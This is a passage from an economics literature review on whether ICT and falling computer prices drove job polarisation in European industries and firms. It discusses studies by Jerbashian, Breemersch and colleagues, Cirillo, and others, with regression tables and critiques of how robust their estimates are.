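Jerbashian sorts occupations into the three pay groups that Goos and colleagues used in 2014 and tracks each group's share of hours worked in ten broad industries. The data cover Austria, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and the UK. Like the 2014 study, the analysis excludes agriculture, mining, public administration and education.

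The design doesn't use how much ICT each European industry bought, since an industry's staffing could influence its purchases. It uses the price of computers instead, and asks whether falling prices changed the mix of jobs more in industries that depend more on computers. The equation is:

share of hours = β × (dependence of the industry on IT × 1 / price of IT) + fixed effects

IT here means computers and software, but not communication equipment. An industry's dependence on IT is the share of value added that paid for IT in the same American industry, averaged over 1993 to 2007. It ranges from 5.7 per cent in finance to 0.4 per cent in construction and in hotels and restaurants, with manufacturing at 1.2 per cent. The IT price is the price of new IT relative to the price of what industries produce, and it fell by 93 per cent in Germany. The fixed effects cover each country-industry pair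 and each country-year pair.

The price of computers varies little between countries and hardly at all between industries, so it mostly measures the passage of time. In effect, Jerbashian tests whether computer-dependent industries moved away from middle-paid work faster than other industries as computers got cheaper. Any other trend that favoured professionals in finance during those years would give the same result.

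The table gives β for all workers and for separate groups, with standard errors in brackets.

| Workers | High-paid share | Middle-paid share | Low-paid share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.217 (0.026) | −0.212 (0.022) | −0.005 (0.017) |
| Men | +0.156 (0.028) | −0.152 (0.028) | −0.004 (0.020) |
| Women | +0.235 (0.034) | −0.237 (0.033) | +0.001 (0.019) |
| Under 32 | +0.220 (0.038) | −0.220 (0.041) | 0.000 (0.020) |
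| 32 to 47 | +0.235 (0.033) | −0.232 (0.031) | −0.004 (0.019) |
| Over 47 | +0.160 (0.034) | −0.133 (0.026) | −0.028 (0.025) |

As computers got cheaper, the middle-paid share of work fell in the industries that depended on them, and the high-paid share rose by almost the same amount. The low-paid share shows no systematic change, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a change close in size to the other two.

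Jerbashian compares the most IT-dependent industry with the least dependent one, and the lowest IT price in the data with the highest. This gives the largest difference the data allow, which is 18.3 percentage points more high-paid work and 17.9 points less middle-paid work. The printed prices and dependence figures give only about 14 points for each. Most comparisons give much smaller differences. Given the fall in IT prices in Germany, the estimates imply that the high-paid share rose about 10 points more in finance than in manufacturing, and only about 3 points more in wholesale and retail than in construction.

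Finance depends on computers three times as much as any other industry, so it might account for the whole result. In a later draft, Jerbashian removed the quarter of industries that spent most on IT in each country and year. The estimates became +0.395 and −0.416, nearly twice as large as the main ones, although Jerbashian describes them as close. The association therefore holds without the heaviest spenders, but its size depends on which industries are in the sample.

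### Differences by sex, age and education

The shift was about 50% larger among women than among men. The difference is just under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Jerbashian first suggested that women have an advantage in communication and social skills, which computers complement. In the later draft, Jerbashian proposed instead that men's physical strength makes them more productive in middle-paid manual jobs, so they had less reason to leave them. Jerbashian did not test either explanation in these drafts.

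For workers over 47, the estimates are about 30 per cent smaller at the top and 40 per cent smaller in the middle than for younger workers. One possible reason is that people in routine jobs build up skills specific to their occupation, which makes changing occupation harder late in a career. That would fit a slow decline in which firms stop hiring young clerks but keep older ones until they retire, although the data on shares can't distinguish workers who left from those who were never hired. The abstract of Jerbashian's published 2019 version repeats the main results and the difference between men and women.

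The 2016 version also separates workers by education. The shift towards high-paid occupations was about twice as strong among the middle-educated (+0.294) as among the highly educated (+0.147) or the least educated (+0.152). So the group whose share of pay suffered most from ICT in the first study also moved most between occupations in the second, and many of them seem to have moved up. The share of middle-educated workers' hours in low-paid occupations fell by a small but statistically significant amount (−0.071, standard error 0.025), whereas it would be expected to rise if computers were pushing displaced clerks into cleaning and waiting tables.

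### The missing effect on low-paid work

Both studies find a shift from the middle to the top, whether measured as pay by education or hours by occupation. They are only partly independent, since eight countries appear in both, both take their ICT data from EU KLEMS, and both use American industries to identify which industries suit computers. Their agreement still adds some support for the finding, because the outcomes come from different data and the weaknesses of the education groups don't apply to the occupations.

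Neither study shows ICT creating low-paid jobs. The closest evidence comes from Michaels and colleagues, who found that one point more ICT was associated with a 2.0 per cent rise in the total pay of the least educated relative to that of the middle group (standard error 1.0). The least educated group's share of pay still more than halved. When they split the relative rise into hours and hourly wages, neither part was distinguishable from zero.

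A follow-up covering 2001 to 2014 gives even less support to the idea that ICT expands both high-paid and low-paid work. In *Trade in Information Technologies and Changes in the Demand for Occupations*, Jerbashian (2019) found that falling IT prices raised demand for high-paid occupations and reduced demand for low-paid ones. The effects of technology and trade are also hard to separate, because imports from China helped to make computers cheaper in Europe. Jerbashian attributes between 20 and 95 per cent of the effect of falling IT prices to trade with China, a range too wide to show much more than that the link exists.

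But these designs could miss an indirect effect on low-paid work. They compare the mix of workers within industries, whereas low-paid work grew mainly because industries that use a lot of it expanded. If computers make bankers richer and the bankers eat out more often, restaurants hire more waiters, even though restaurants bought almost no computers and may not have changed their mix of staff.

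## Manufacturing compared with services and other industries

Michaels and colleagues and Jerbashian estimated one relationship between ICT and jobs for the whole economy. But a computer that steers a machine tool does different work from one that processes insurance claims, and one that takes restaurant bookings may not replace any workers. Breemersch and colleagues therefore studied manufacturing separately from other private industries. In manufacturing, more ICT was associated with more high-paid workers relative to middle-paid ones. In the other industries, this link disappeared in their stricter test, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that ICT had no polarising effect there.

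### The regressions

Breemersch and colleagues ran two regressions for each part of the economy, using data for 1996 to 2007. The one for high-paid polarisation is:

ln(high-paid ÷ middle-paid workers) = α ln(ICT) + β ln(R&D) + γ ln(offshoring) + δ (Chinese imports) + fixed effects

The measure of low-paid polarisation uses low-paid workers in place of high-paid ones. ICT is measured as ICT capital per hour worked, R&D as research spending relative to value added, and Chinese imports as net import penetration from China. Offshoring is the share of an industry's export value that comes from abroad, for example from imported parts in an exported car.

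Manufacturing is divided into two-digit industries, such as textiles and chemicals. The rest of the private economy is divided into only seven broad sectors: energy and water supply, construction, trade, hotels and restaurants, transport and communication, finance, and real estate and business services. Agriculture, mining and public services are excluded. Each industry is weighted by its share of private employment.

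Every regression has fixed effects for each industry in each country. The looser version adds measures of union membership, employment protection and minimum wages. The stricter version replaces these measures with fixed effects for each country in each year. The table gives α, with standard errors in brackets.

| Controls | Manufacturing, high to middle | Manufacturing, low to middle | Other industries, high to middle | Other industries, low to middle |
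|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 0.250 (0.040) | 0.113 (0.094) | 0.185 (0.032) | 0.133 (0.038) |
| Stricter | 0.128 (0.054) | 0.003 (0.077) | −0.049 (0.105) | 0.008 (0.127) |

With the stricter controls, doubling ICT capital per hour in a manufacturing industry raises the ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers by about 9 per cent (2 to the power of 0.128 is 1.09). The range within two standard errors of this estimate is 1 to 18 per cent. A typical manufacturing industry in the data had about 36 high-paid workers for every 100 middle-paid ones, so doubling its ICT capital per hour would be associated with about three more high-paid workers per 100 middle-paid ones. The looser estimate implies a rise of 19 per cent in the ratio.

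In manufacturing, ICT had no clear effect on the ratio of low-paid workers, such as cleaners and labourers, to middle-paid workers, such as machine operators and craft workers, under either set of controls. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. If ICT changed the mix of factory jobs, it did so by favouring engineers and managers over the middle-paid group.

In these regressions, ICT's association with polarisation is more robust than those of the other measures of technology and globalisation, apart from Chinese imports. Research spending had a clear association with high-paid polarisation under the looser controls (0.092, standard error 0.022) but not under the stricter ones (0.029, standard error 0.027). The ICT estimate stayed at 0.13 when Breemersch and colleagues replaced research spending with patents per employee, and was nearly unchanged, at 0.135, when they separated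 imports from China and exports to China.

Breemersch and colleagues report no link between offshoring and polarisation, but their estimate for high-paid workers is statistically significant with looser controls (0.357, standard error 0.155). It falls to −0.075 with stricter controls. Within the period studied, offshoring data exist only for 1995, 2000 and 2005, and the researchers interpolated linearly between those years. This removes most of the year-to-year variation needed for an estimate with stricter controls, so offshoring may look weaker than ICT partly because its data are worse.

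### Why the link disappears outside manufacturing

Under the looser controls, the results for other private industries are similar to those for manufacturing. Doubling ICT is associated with about 14 per cent more high-paid workers and about 10 per cent more low-paid workers, relative to middle-paid workers. The estimate for low-paid workers is almost the same in the other industries (0.133) as in manufacturing (0.113), but only the former is statistically significant, mainly because it is more precise.

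Both associations disappear under the stricter controls, and the remaining estimates are very imprecise. For high-paid workers, two standard errors either side of −0.049 give a range from −0.26 to 0.16, so doubling ICT could go with anything from a 16 per cent fall in the ratio to a 12 per cent rise. The range includes both zero and 0.128, the estimate for manufacturing. For low-paid workers, the range is even wider, from −0.25 to 0.26.

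Comparing the two estimates for high-paid workers directly leads to the same conclusion. They differ by 0.177, with a standard error of about 0.12 if their errors are unrelated, so chance could easily have produced the gap. Only one of the estimates is statistically significant, but that does not establish that the two sectors differ.

The estimates become less precise because the stricter controls leave only the differences between industries in the same country and year. Manufacturing has many industries to compare, and the standard error for high-paid workers rises only from 0.040 to 0.054. Outside manufacturing, there are at most seven sectors per country, and the standard error more than triples, from 0.032 to 0.105. Breemersch and colleagues acknowledge that technology could have affected these sectors in different ways, and that their data are not detailed enough to find out.

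*Labour Market Polarization in Advanced Countries*, an earlier version of the study published by the OECD, gave technology a larger role in these industries. Its summary lists technological change and offshoring as the most relevant forces behind polarisation within private industries outside manufacturing. The later version shows similar results under looser controls, with ICT linked to both kinds of polarisation and offshoring to low-paid polarisation. The change in emphasis therefore seems to reflect stricter controls for national trends rather than new evidence that services were unaffected.

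There are other reasons to expect a link in services. Finance used by far the most ICT per hour of the seven sectors and had one of the largest falls in the middle-paid share of jobs. Hotels and construction used the least ICT and had the smallest changes. The fixed effects exclude such comparisons between sectors, because banks and hotels differ in many other ways. Jerbashian, who studied mostly service industries, relied on such comparisons and found a shift from middle-paid to high-paid work.

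### What "a third" means

Breemersch and colleagues estimate that, on average, ICT accounted for about 33 per cent of high-paid polarisation within manufacturing, and Chinese imports for another 4 per cent. The ICT estimate covers only the rise in the ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers. They calculated it by multiplying each country's growth in ICT by 0.128 to predict the rise in this ratio, then dividing the predicted rise by the actual one.

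Averages give roughly the same result. ICT capital per hour in manufacturing industries grew about 2.4-fold between 1998 and 2007. Raising 2.4 to the power of 0.128 gives 1.12, a predicted rise of 12 per cent in the ratio of high-paid to middle-paid workers. The actual ratio in manufacturing rose by about a third, from roughly 32 to 43 high-paid workers for every 100 middle-paid ones. The predicted rise is a little over a third of the actual one.

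The 33 per cent figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimated elasticity. ICT would account for only about 5 per cent of high-paid polarisation in manufacturing if the true elasticity were two standard errors lower, and about 61 per cent if it were two standard errors higher.

The average also leaves out a few countries that lacked data on ICT or Chinese imports for the first or last year. Breemersch and colleagues dropped three more, the Czech Republic, Hungary and the Netherlands, because high-paid polarisation in their manufacturing was so small that the model predicted about twice as much as occurred. Leaving them out lowers the average share that the model "explains", but it also makes the model look more reliable than it is.

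Manufacturing is only one part of the economy. High-paid work within manufacturing added 1.19 points to European polarisation, out of a total of 6.3 points. A third of that contribution is about 0.4 points, or roughly 6 per cent of the total. The range from 5 to 61 per cent of the contribution is equivalent to about 1 to 12 per cent of the total.

The 6 per cent figure is rough because it applies an average from some of the countries to a total for all 19, and treats a share of the change in a ratio as a share of the change in employment. More importantly, it leaves out any effect of ICT outside manufacturing, where the data can't show whether ICT mattered, and any growth or decline of industries caused by computers.

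The missing contribution from ICT in the seven other private sectors could be large. High-paid work within those sectors contributed about 1.5 points to the total. If ICT accounted for a third of that as well, its contribution would more than double, to about 0.9 points, or 14 per cent of the total. The regressions neither establish this nor rule it out.

### Differences between countries

The model explains between 5 per cent (Slovenia) and 76 per cent (Germany) of high-paid polarisation in manufacturing. These figures combine the contributions of ICT and Chinese imports, but ICT contributes more in every country.

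The calculation uses the same elasticity for every country, so the percentages differ only because of how much ICT and Chinese imports grew and how much the mix of jobs changed. Slovenia had strong high-paid polarisation, so the predicted effect is a small part of a large change. A country with the same growth in ICT but less polarisation would have a higher percentage. The figures therefore don't mean that computers affected German factories fifteen times as much as Slovenian ones.

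To test whether the effect itself differs, Breemersch and colleagues let the coefficients vary between four groups, which contain 16 of the 19 countries. The table gives the elasticities with the stricter controls. Each elasticity in the last three rows is the western Europe figure plus that group's estimated difference from it.

| Country group | Manufacturing, high to middle | Manufacturing, low to middle | Other industries, high to middle | Other industries, low to middle |
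|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Netherlands | 0.199 | 0.071 | −0.126 | −0.074 |
| Denmark, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Ireland, UK | 0.110 | −0.040 | 0.023 | 0.258 |
| Italy, Spain | 0.165 | 0.095 | −0.062 | −0.167 |
| Czech Republic, Hungary, Slovenia | 0.029 | −0.081 | −0.011 | 0.430 |

The link between ICT and high-paid work in manufacturing is strongest in western Europe and close to zero in central Europe. Breemersch and colleagues suggest that foreign companies moved routine factory work to central and southern Europe because labour was cheaper there, which would have supported middle-paid jobs. This explanation is plausible for countries such as Hungary, but the elasticity in Italy and Spain is close to that in western Europe. None of these differences between country groups is statistically significant by the usual standard, so the pattern may be due to chance.

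The most striking estimate, an elasticity of 0.430 for low-paid work outside manufacturing in central Europe, deserves little weight. It differs significantly from the estimate for western Europe, but it is based on three countries with at most seven sectors each, and it is about zero with the looser controls.

Labour market institutions don't explain the differences well. Breemersch and colleagues compared other countries with Belgium, Finland, Italy and Slovenia, which are above the median for union membership, employment protection and centralisation of wage bargaining. ICT had much the same association with high-paid work in both groups. In manufacturing, its association with low-paid work was more negative in the four countries, which could suggest that strong institutions protected middle-paid work relative to low-paid work. But offshoring showed the opposite pattern there, and the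 researchers concluded that both results probably reflect something other than institutions.

### Upskilling in factories, polarisation in services

In *Employment Polarisation in European industries*, Cirillo (2016) studied 35 industries in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the UK from 1999 to 2011, and found relative upskilling in manufacturing and polarisation in services. The abstract of the published version, *Job polarization in European industries* (2018), also reports polarisation mainly in services.

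This agrees, for factories, with the finding that ICT was associated with polarisation in manufacturing but not clearly elsewhere. Breemersch and colleagues found that high-paid work within manufacturing grew relative to the middle while low-paid work hardly changed. They call this polarisation, a term they also use when only the top end grows, while Cirillo calls much the same pattern upskilling.

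Cirillo also groups occupations differently, by level of education and position in the firm as well as pay, and two of the groups combine occupations from different pay bands.

| Cirillo's group | Occupations | Pay bands used elsewhere in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Managers, professionals, technicians | High |
| Clerks | Office clerks, service and sales workers | Middle and low |
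| Craft workers | Craft workers, skilled farm workers | Middle (farm workers usually left out) |
| Manual workers | Machine operators, drivers, cleaners, labourers | Middle and low |

Growth among managers and manual workers is therefore not the same as job polarisation by pay. If a delivery company hires drivers, the bottom group grows in Cirillo's classification, but the middle group grows in the usual one. If a care home hires carers, Cirillo's clerical group grows, although carers are among the lowest-paid workers.

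*Technology and Occupations in Business Cycles* (Cirillo, Pianta and Nascia, 2018) uses the same groups and countries. It finds that during the expansion of 2002 to 2007, manufacturing employment grew only among managers, while new jobs in services followed a polarised pattern. An earlier version, *The Dynamics of Skills* (2015), covers the whole period from 1999 to 2011 and reports that service industries added mostly managers, but also clerks and manual workers. Craft workers fared worse than manual workers in both sectors. The clerical group includes shop assistants, carers and waiters, so its growth in services could easily reflect more low-paid work rather than more office clerks.

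The pattern varies with the business cycle. Across all their industries, Cirillo and colleagues report that between 2002 and 2007 the number of managers grew by an average of 3.6 per cent a year and manual workers by 0.8 per cent, with small losses for clerks and craft workers. Between 2007 and 2011, the number of managers was stable, while craft and manual workers each declined by nearly 6 per cent a year. This looks like upgrading, whereas Torrejón Pérez and colleagues found that the same crisis polarised employment. Part of the difference is probably due to how the studies classify machine operators. Cirillo and colleagues place them in the bottom group, but they are mostly in the middle of a pay ranking, so a factory closure appears as a loss at the bottom in one study and in the middle in the other.

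Cirillo's studies provide more evidence about how jobs changed than about ICT. They measure technology with innovation surveys, which record how many firms introduced new products or new processes. During the expansion, new products were associated with job growth only among managers. A related study, *Technology, employment and skills* (Cirillo, 2017), covers 2000 to 2014 and finds that new processes were associated with job losses among clerks, craft workers and manual workers. A new process may be an accounting system or a conveyor belt, so these results don't separate ICT from other technology.

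### Digital investment after the financial crisis

*Digital technologies, employment, and skills* (Reljic, Evangelista and Pianta, 2021) comes closest to filling this gap. It covers 18 manufacturing and 23 service industries in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK between 2009 and 2014, after the data of Breemersch and colleagues end.

Reljic and colleagues distinguish two ways an industry can use digital technology. It can invest in its own computers, communication equipment, software and databases, or buy electronics, telecommunications and computer services as inputs. They expected investment to accompany restructuring and job cuts, and digital inputs to accompany better products and growing employment.

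The table gives their estimates for total employment, which control for demand, wages, education, innovation and offshoring. The first row shows the difference in annual employment growth, in percentage points, associated with €1,000 more digital investment per employee each year. The second shows the difference associated with a one-point rise in the digital share of purchased inputs. Standard errors are in brackets.

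| Measure | Manufacturing | Services |
|---|---|---|
| Digital investment per employee | −0.214 (0.032) | −0.101 (0.031) |
| Digital share of purchased inputs | +0.017 (0.018) | +0.042 (0.015) |

Industries that invested more in ICT had weaker employment growth in both manufacturing and services, and the association was about twice as strong in manufacturing. This difference is statistically significant, unlike the one in the earlier regressions. Digital inputs were associated with job growth in services and had no clear association with it in manufacturing, but the two estimates are too close to establish that the sectors differ.

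But the sector gap is not robust. The working paper, *Digital technologies, employment and skills* (Reljic, Evangelista and Pianta, 2019), reports equivalent estimates for digital investment of −0.118 in manufacturing and −0.086 in services, a difference well within the margin of error. Among other differences between the two versions, the working paper uses investment per employee in 2009, while the published version averages it over the whole period. If an industry lays off workers after 2009, its average investment per employee rises even if it buys no more computers, which may make the published estimates too negative.

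These figures also concern the number of jobs, not the mix of occupations. Reljic and colleagues combined manufacturing and services when they estimated the link with digital investment separately for each of Cirillo's four occupational groups. The table compares the two versions of their study.

| Group | Published version, 2021 | Working paper, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | −0.027 (0.030) | +0.148 (0.042) |
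| Clerks | −0.204 (0.058) | −0.122 (0.064) |
| Craft workers | +0.048 (0.124) | −0.158 (0.191) |
| Manual workers | −0.126 (0.120) | −0.174 (0.193) |

In the working paper, managers gained where digital investment was high, but the published version does not show this gain. In both versions, clerical employment grew more slowly where industries invested more, and it also grew more slowly relative to managers. The gap between the two groups is 0.18 points in one version and 0.27 in the other. These results are consistent with ICT shifting employment from the middle towards the top, and they extend the evidence beyond 2007.

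It is still weak evidence about polarisation. The clerical group includes low-paid service workers, so its losses may not have come from the middle of the pay scale. Neither version detects a gain for manual workers. A change in the occupation codes in 2011 also left a serious gap in the data. Reljic and colleagues reconstructed the 2009 mix of occupations in each industry from the 2011 mix, or the 2012 mix for Germany, so their figures contain almost no information about how the mix changed in the first two years. Where EU KLEMS had ICT data only for a broad sector, they gave each industry within it the same figure.

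Reljic and colleagues say they do not aim to test for causal effects, but their results suggest that "more ICT" is too crude a description of digitalisation. An engineering firm that installs its own software to cut costs and a consultancy that buys cloud services to sell a new product are both digitalising, but they may need quite different staff.

### Why the sectors might differ

The data don't establish that ICT worked differently in services, so any explanation for a difference is provisional. Slower adoption in services can be ruled out, at least in proportion to the ICT they already had. Between 1998 and 2007, ICT capital per hour grew about 2.4-fold in the average manufacturing industry and about 2.3-fold in the average sector outside manufacturing.

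The kind of middle-paid work in each industry may better explain the difference. In manufacturing, many middle-paid workers are machine operators and craft workers, while in finance a large share are clerks. Hotels and restaurants have so few middle-paid workers that even very effective software could hardly reduce the middle-paid share. The regressions outside manufacturing estimate a single elasticity for all seven sectors, so a strong effect in banks and none in hotels could average out to an effect too small to detect with so few sectors.

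Manufacturers also spend much more on research, an average of 4.9 per cent of value added compared with 1 per cent or less in each of the other private sectors. A manufacturer can design a product in one place and have it made in another, so engineers may make up a growing share of its remaining staff. A hotel can't move its cleaning elsewhere. Computers make it easier to separate design from production, but they aren't necessarily the reason firms do it.

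Cirillo and colleagues link job losses in manufacturing mainly to new processes, and the polarised growth of services mainly to rising demand. A factory that automates while its sales are stable needs fewer operators, but a growing retailer that automates its accounts may still hire shop assistants for its new shops. ICT could then raise the ratio of managers to clerks in both firms, while the number of low-paid workers grows only at the retailer.

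Working conditions may also matter. Cirillo describes manufacturing jobs as full-time and often unionised, and service jobs as more often part-time and low-quality. An employer who can hire people for a few hours a week at low pay has less reason to automate their jobs and can add staff cheaply when business improves. This would help explain why low-paid work grew mainly through the expansion of service industries, regardless of whether they bought many computers.

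## Evidence from firms and workers

Industry data can't show whether the insurers that bought software were the ones that cut clerical jobs. Researchers need records of individual firms and their workers to find out.

### Change inside firms and reallocation among them

Suppose an industry consists of two accountancy firms with 50 staff each. Clerks hold 30 of the jobs at firm A, which still does most things on paper, and 10 of the jobs at firm B. The table shows three ways clerks' share of the industry's jobs could fall from 40% to 30%.

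| What happens | Clerks at firm A | Clerks at firm B | Clerks at new firm C | Clerks per 100 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | – | 40 |
| Firm A replaces ten clerks with accountants | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | – | 30 |
| Firm B takes half of firm A's business | 15 of 25 | 15 of 75 | – | 30 |
| Firm A closes and firm C opens | – | 10 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 |

Industry decompositions count all three cases as within-industry change, although an employer changes its own mix of staff only when firm A replaces clerks.

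Computers could cause a firm's clerks to lose their jobs in two ways. The firm might buy software that does their work, or a competitor that already has the software might take the firm's customers by charging less. A study that compares each firm's computers with changes in its own staff would detect only the first effect.

### Technical staff in French firms

In *The March of the Techies*, Harrigan, Reshef and Toubal (2021) used administrative records on the entire French private sector from 1994 to 2007. They found that the employment shares of high-wage and low-wage occupations grew, while the middle-wage share shrank. Changes in the composition of firms within industries produced most of this polarisation. Adjustments inside firms and the growth and decline of whole industries contributed much less.

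Harrigan and colleagues use the share of a firm's employees in technology-related occupations, whom they call "techies", as a sign of how likely the firm is to adopt new technology. Firms with more techies grew faster, and the researchers conclude that techies were an important force behind job polarisation in France.

This measure tracks ICT use less directly than spending on computers does. A firm may hire engineers and expand because it has a successful new product, whatever software it uses. Most classifications also count engineers and technicians as high-paid, so the high-paid share rises almost automatically when firms that employ many of them expand. It is less obvious why their expansion should create low-paid jobs.

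The French records help with the earlier dispute over whether low-paid work in France grew. In a CEPREMAP reply (2021) to the government policy body France Stratégie, the French researchers argued that these nearly complete records suit the question better than the labour force survey. The records show a clear U shape, with growth at both ends of the pay scale. Goos and colleagues, using survey data, had found a small fall in the French low-paid share over almost the same years.

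### New and continuing firms in Finland

Kerr, Maczulskij and Maliranta, in *Within and between firm trends in job polarization*, followed Finnish firms and their employees from 2000 to 2014. The share of high-level abstract work grew largely within continuing firms, whereas low-level service jobs increased mostly through the entry of new firms.

The two ends of the pay scale may therefore have grown for different reasons. An engineering company that replaces draughtsmen with designers adds high-paid jobs by changing its own staff, while new cleaning companies add low-paid jobs without any existing firm reorganising. Some of those cleaning jobs may be existing jobs that factories have outsourced to a new contractor.

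The Finnish study's 2016 working paper reports that routine jobs disappeared both inside continuing firms and through the entry and exit of firms. Firms with high research spending and ICT use were more likely to lay off process and production workers. This is direct evidence that adopting firms shed middle-paid staff, but it is only a correlation and doesn't separate ICT use from research spending. The paper also links polarisation inside continuing firms to trade and outsourcing.

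Kerr and colleagues, who followed individual people, also found that moves between occupations inside continuing firms brought some upgrading, while people entering the labour force and retiring from it contributed to polarisation. This fits Jerbashian's results by age, which could mean that firms keep older clerks until they retire and don't replace them. The Danish textile workers who lost out to Chinese imports fared worse, since many of them moved into lower-paid jobs.

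### Broadband in Norway

Firms that adopt a technology usually differ from those that don't. In Norway, firms with more graduates and more computers took up broadband sooner once it became available. If these firms were compared with others, differences that existed before broadband arrived would look like effects of broadband.

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, avoided this problem by using differences in when places got broadband. In the late 1990s the Norwegian parliament decided to bring broadband to the whole country at a uniform price. Public money was limited and mountains and fjords made cables expensive, so the state-owned company Telenor reached different municipalities in different years. Akerman and colleagues measured the share of households in each municipality that could get broadband from 2001 to 2007, whether or not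 they subscribed. They compared each municipality with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country.

This approach works only if wages and employment were not already following different trends in the places that got broadband early. Akerman and colleagues found that the timing of access was unrelated to a municipality's earlier growth in wages and employment, its industries or its workers' skills. Towns did get access earlier than rural areas until 2002, but the results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for different urban and rural trends, or when they left out Oslo and the other big cities.

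The table gives the estimated effect of going from no to full availability, with standard errors in brackets. The last two columns concern output elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in a firm's value added when it spends 1 per cent more on one group of workers.

| Education | Hourly wage (%) | Employment rate (points) | Output elasticity without broadband | Change in output elasticity |
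|---|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | +2.0 (0.7) | +2.3 (0.9) | 0.134 | +0.065 (0.014) |
| High school only | −0.8 (0.6) | +0.4 (0.3) | 0.265 | +0.018 (0.010) |
| No high school diploma | −1.1 (0.3) | −0.4 (0.2) | 0.298 | −0.027 (0.009) |

Broadband made graduates more productive, better paid and more likely to have a job, and it lowered the wages and productivity of the least educated. The estimates for the middle-educated are slightly better than those for the least educated in every column that measures a change. Skill bias predicts this pattern, whereas polarisation of demand by education would have left the middle-educated doing worse than both other groups. In the main estimates of Michaels and colleagues, by contrast, the middle-educated lost most.

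Akerman and colleagues found similar results among firms that sell on world markets, where Norwegian demand matters little. This suggests that the effects did not come from households getting broadband and, for example, buying different things. Broadband availability also did not make firms more likely to take orders online. A 10-point rise in availability led about 2.3 per cent more firms to adopt broadband. The share of workers using computers did not rise at the same time, so the estimates probably reflect broadband itself rather than a general renewal of equipment.

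### What the Norwegian results say about tasks

Akerman and colleagues then replaced education with the tasks that people perform, using American ratings of occupations. A 10-point rise in availability raised the hourly wages of workers at the 75th percentile of abstract work by 0.9 per cent relative to those at the 25th. The same comparison for routine work shows a fall of 0.2 per cent. Wages for manual tasks did not change (coefficient 0.002, standard error 0.012). The estimates were similar when the researchers held education constant, so having a degree does not fully explain the advantage of abstract work.

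Pay therefore moved as the task argument predicts, although the pattern by education looks like skill bias. The two are consistent because routine work in Norway was most common among the least educated. On a standardised index of routine relative to abstract content, workers without a high school diploma scored 0.24, high school graduates 0.18 and college graduates −0.47. A technology that replaced routine work thus hurt the least educated at least as much as the middle group. This supports Fernández Macías and Hurley's objection to premise 2, at least when workers are ranked by schooling.

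The task results cover wages, and only for the roughly half of surveyed workers whose occupation was known. They show that broadband changed what employers would pay for different tasks. Because they don't measure the number of jobs, they don't show that middle-paid occupations shrank.

### A British tax break for computers

Gaggl and Wright (2017), in *A Short-Run View of What Computers Do*, used a tax rule that made ICT cheaper for some British firms than for others of almost the same size. From April 2000 to March 2004, small firms could deduct the full cost of computers, software and advanced mobile phones from their taxable profits in the year of purchase. To count as small, a firm had to meet two of three limits, on revenue, assets and a workforce of 50, but in practice the number of employees nearly always determined whether it qualified. Slightly larger firms could deduct only 40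 or 50 per cent in the first year and had to spread the rest over later years.

A firm with 49 employees should resemble one with 52, apart from eligibility for the tax break. If investment or pay jumps at the 50-employee limit, and only while the tax break is in force, it is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Firms just under the tax break's 50-employee limit spent about £71,000 a year more on software (standard error £24,000) and £13,000 more on hardware (standard error £6,000) than those just over it. Gaggl and Wright found no sign that firms had kept their workforce at 50 to qualify, and their results held when they excluded firms with 48 to 50 employees. Neither workers' pay nor their hours jumped at the limit from 1997 to 1999, before the tax break, or among public employers, which could not claim it.

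They also report no increase in other kinds of investment, which they take as evidence that the tax break did not simply leave firms with more cash. The estimate for machinery, fittings and other non-ICT capital is too imprecise to support this. Its standard error is £233,000, more than three times the effect on software.

The table gives the effects on workers in 2001 to 2004, with standard errors in brackets.

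| Occupations | Usual pay band | Weekly earnings (£) | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals and technicians | High | +42.4 (11.6) | +0.53 (0.22) |
| Sales, clerical and administrative staff | Middle and low | −8.6 (4.8) | −0.53 (0.31) |
| Production, craft and repair workers, operators | Middle | −6.4 (4.7) | −0.11 (0.54) |
| Service workers | Low | +4.5 (4.3) | +0.25 (0.35) |
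| **All workers** | | +23.0 (4.6) | +0.89 (0.26) |

Managers, professionals and technicians clearly gain, by about 8 per cent of their average earnings in small firms. The estimated loss for sales and office staff is about 4 per cent, but the estimates for their earnings and hours are both within two standard errors of zero. The estimates for manual and service workers are compatible with no effect.

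Gaggl and Wright describe these as effects on wages and employment, but the hours column measures average hours per employee in each group, not the number of employees. If a firm dismissed half its clerks and kept the rest on the same hours, the column would show no change. Average hours rose more across all workers than within any of the four groups, which suggests that the mix shifted towards occupations with longer hours, although imprecise estimates could also produce the gap. The study therefore tests how ICT changed demand for different kinds of work, but not whether employment shares polarised.

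### Why the British effects were large and brief

A firm with 50 employees spent about £1,700 more per employee a year on ICT, while average pay rose by about £1,200 a year. Gaggl and Wright suggest that firms reorganised when they bought the equipment, which could explain the size of these effects. In an official innovation survey, firms under the limit were more likely to report advanced management techniques and changes to their organisational structure between 2002 and 2004.

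The survey counted moving production abroad as one such change, so ICT may have affected some jobs by making offshoring easier. If so, a regression that treats ICT and offshoring as competing causes would understate the role of ICT.

The policy made ICT cheaper for four years. The gap it opened between firms on either side of the limit was widest early on and had gone by 2005, even though the firms still had their software. Gaggl and Wright call this something of a mystery. They suggest that larger firms may have raised pay to compete for the same skilled people, or that small firms may have given up their new ways of working.

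Gaggl and Wright also tested a rival to the task argument, that cheaper communication changes the role of managers and widens the pay gaps among them. Pay gaps widened among managers, professionals and technicians as a group, but not clearly among managers alone. They therefore think the task argument fits better, but they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

### When firms own less of their technology

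The Norwegian and British experiments concern the technology of the early 2000s. DeStefano, Johnstone and colleagues (2024) studied newer tools and found that a British tax incentive for capital investment raised investment in IT equipment but slowed the adoption of cloud computing, big data analytics and artificial intelligence. A plausible reason is that a firm that has bought new servers has less need to rent computing power.

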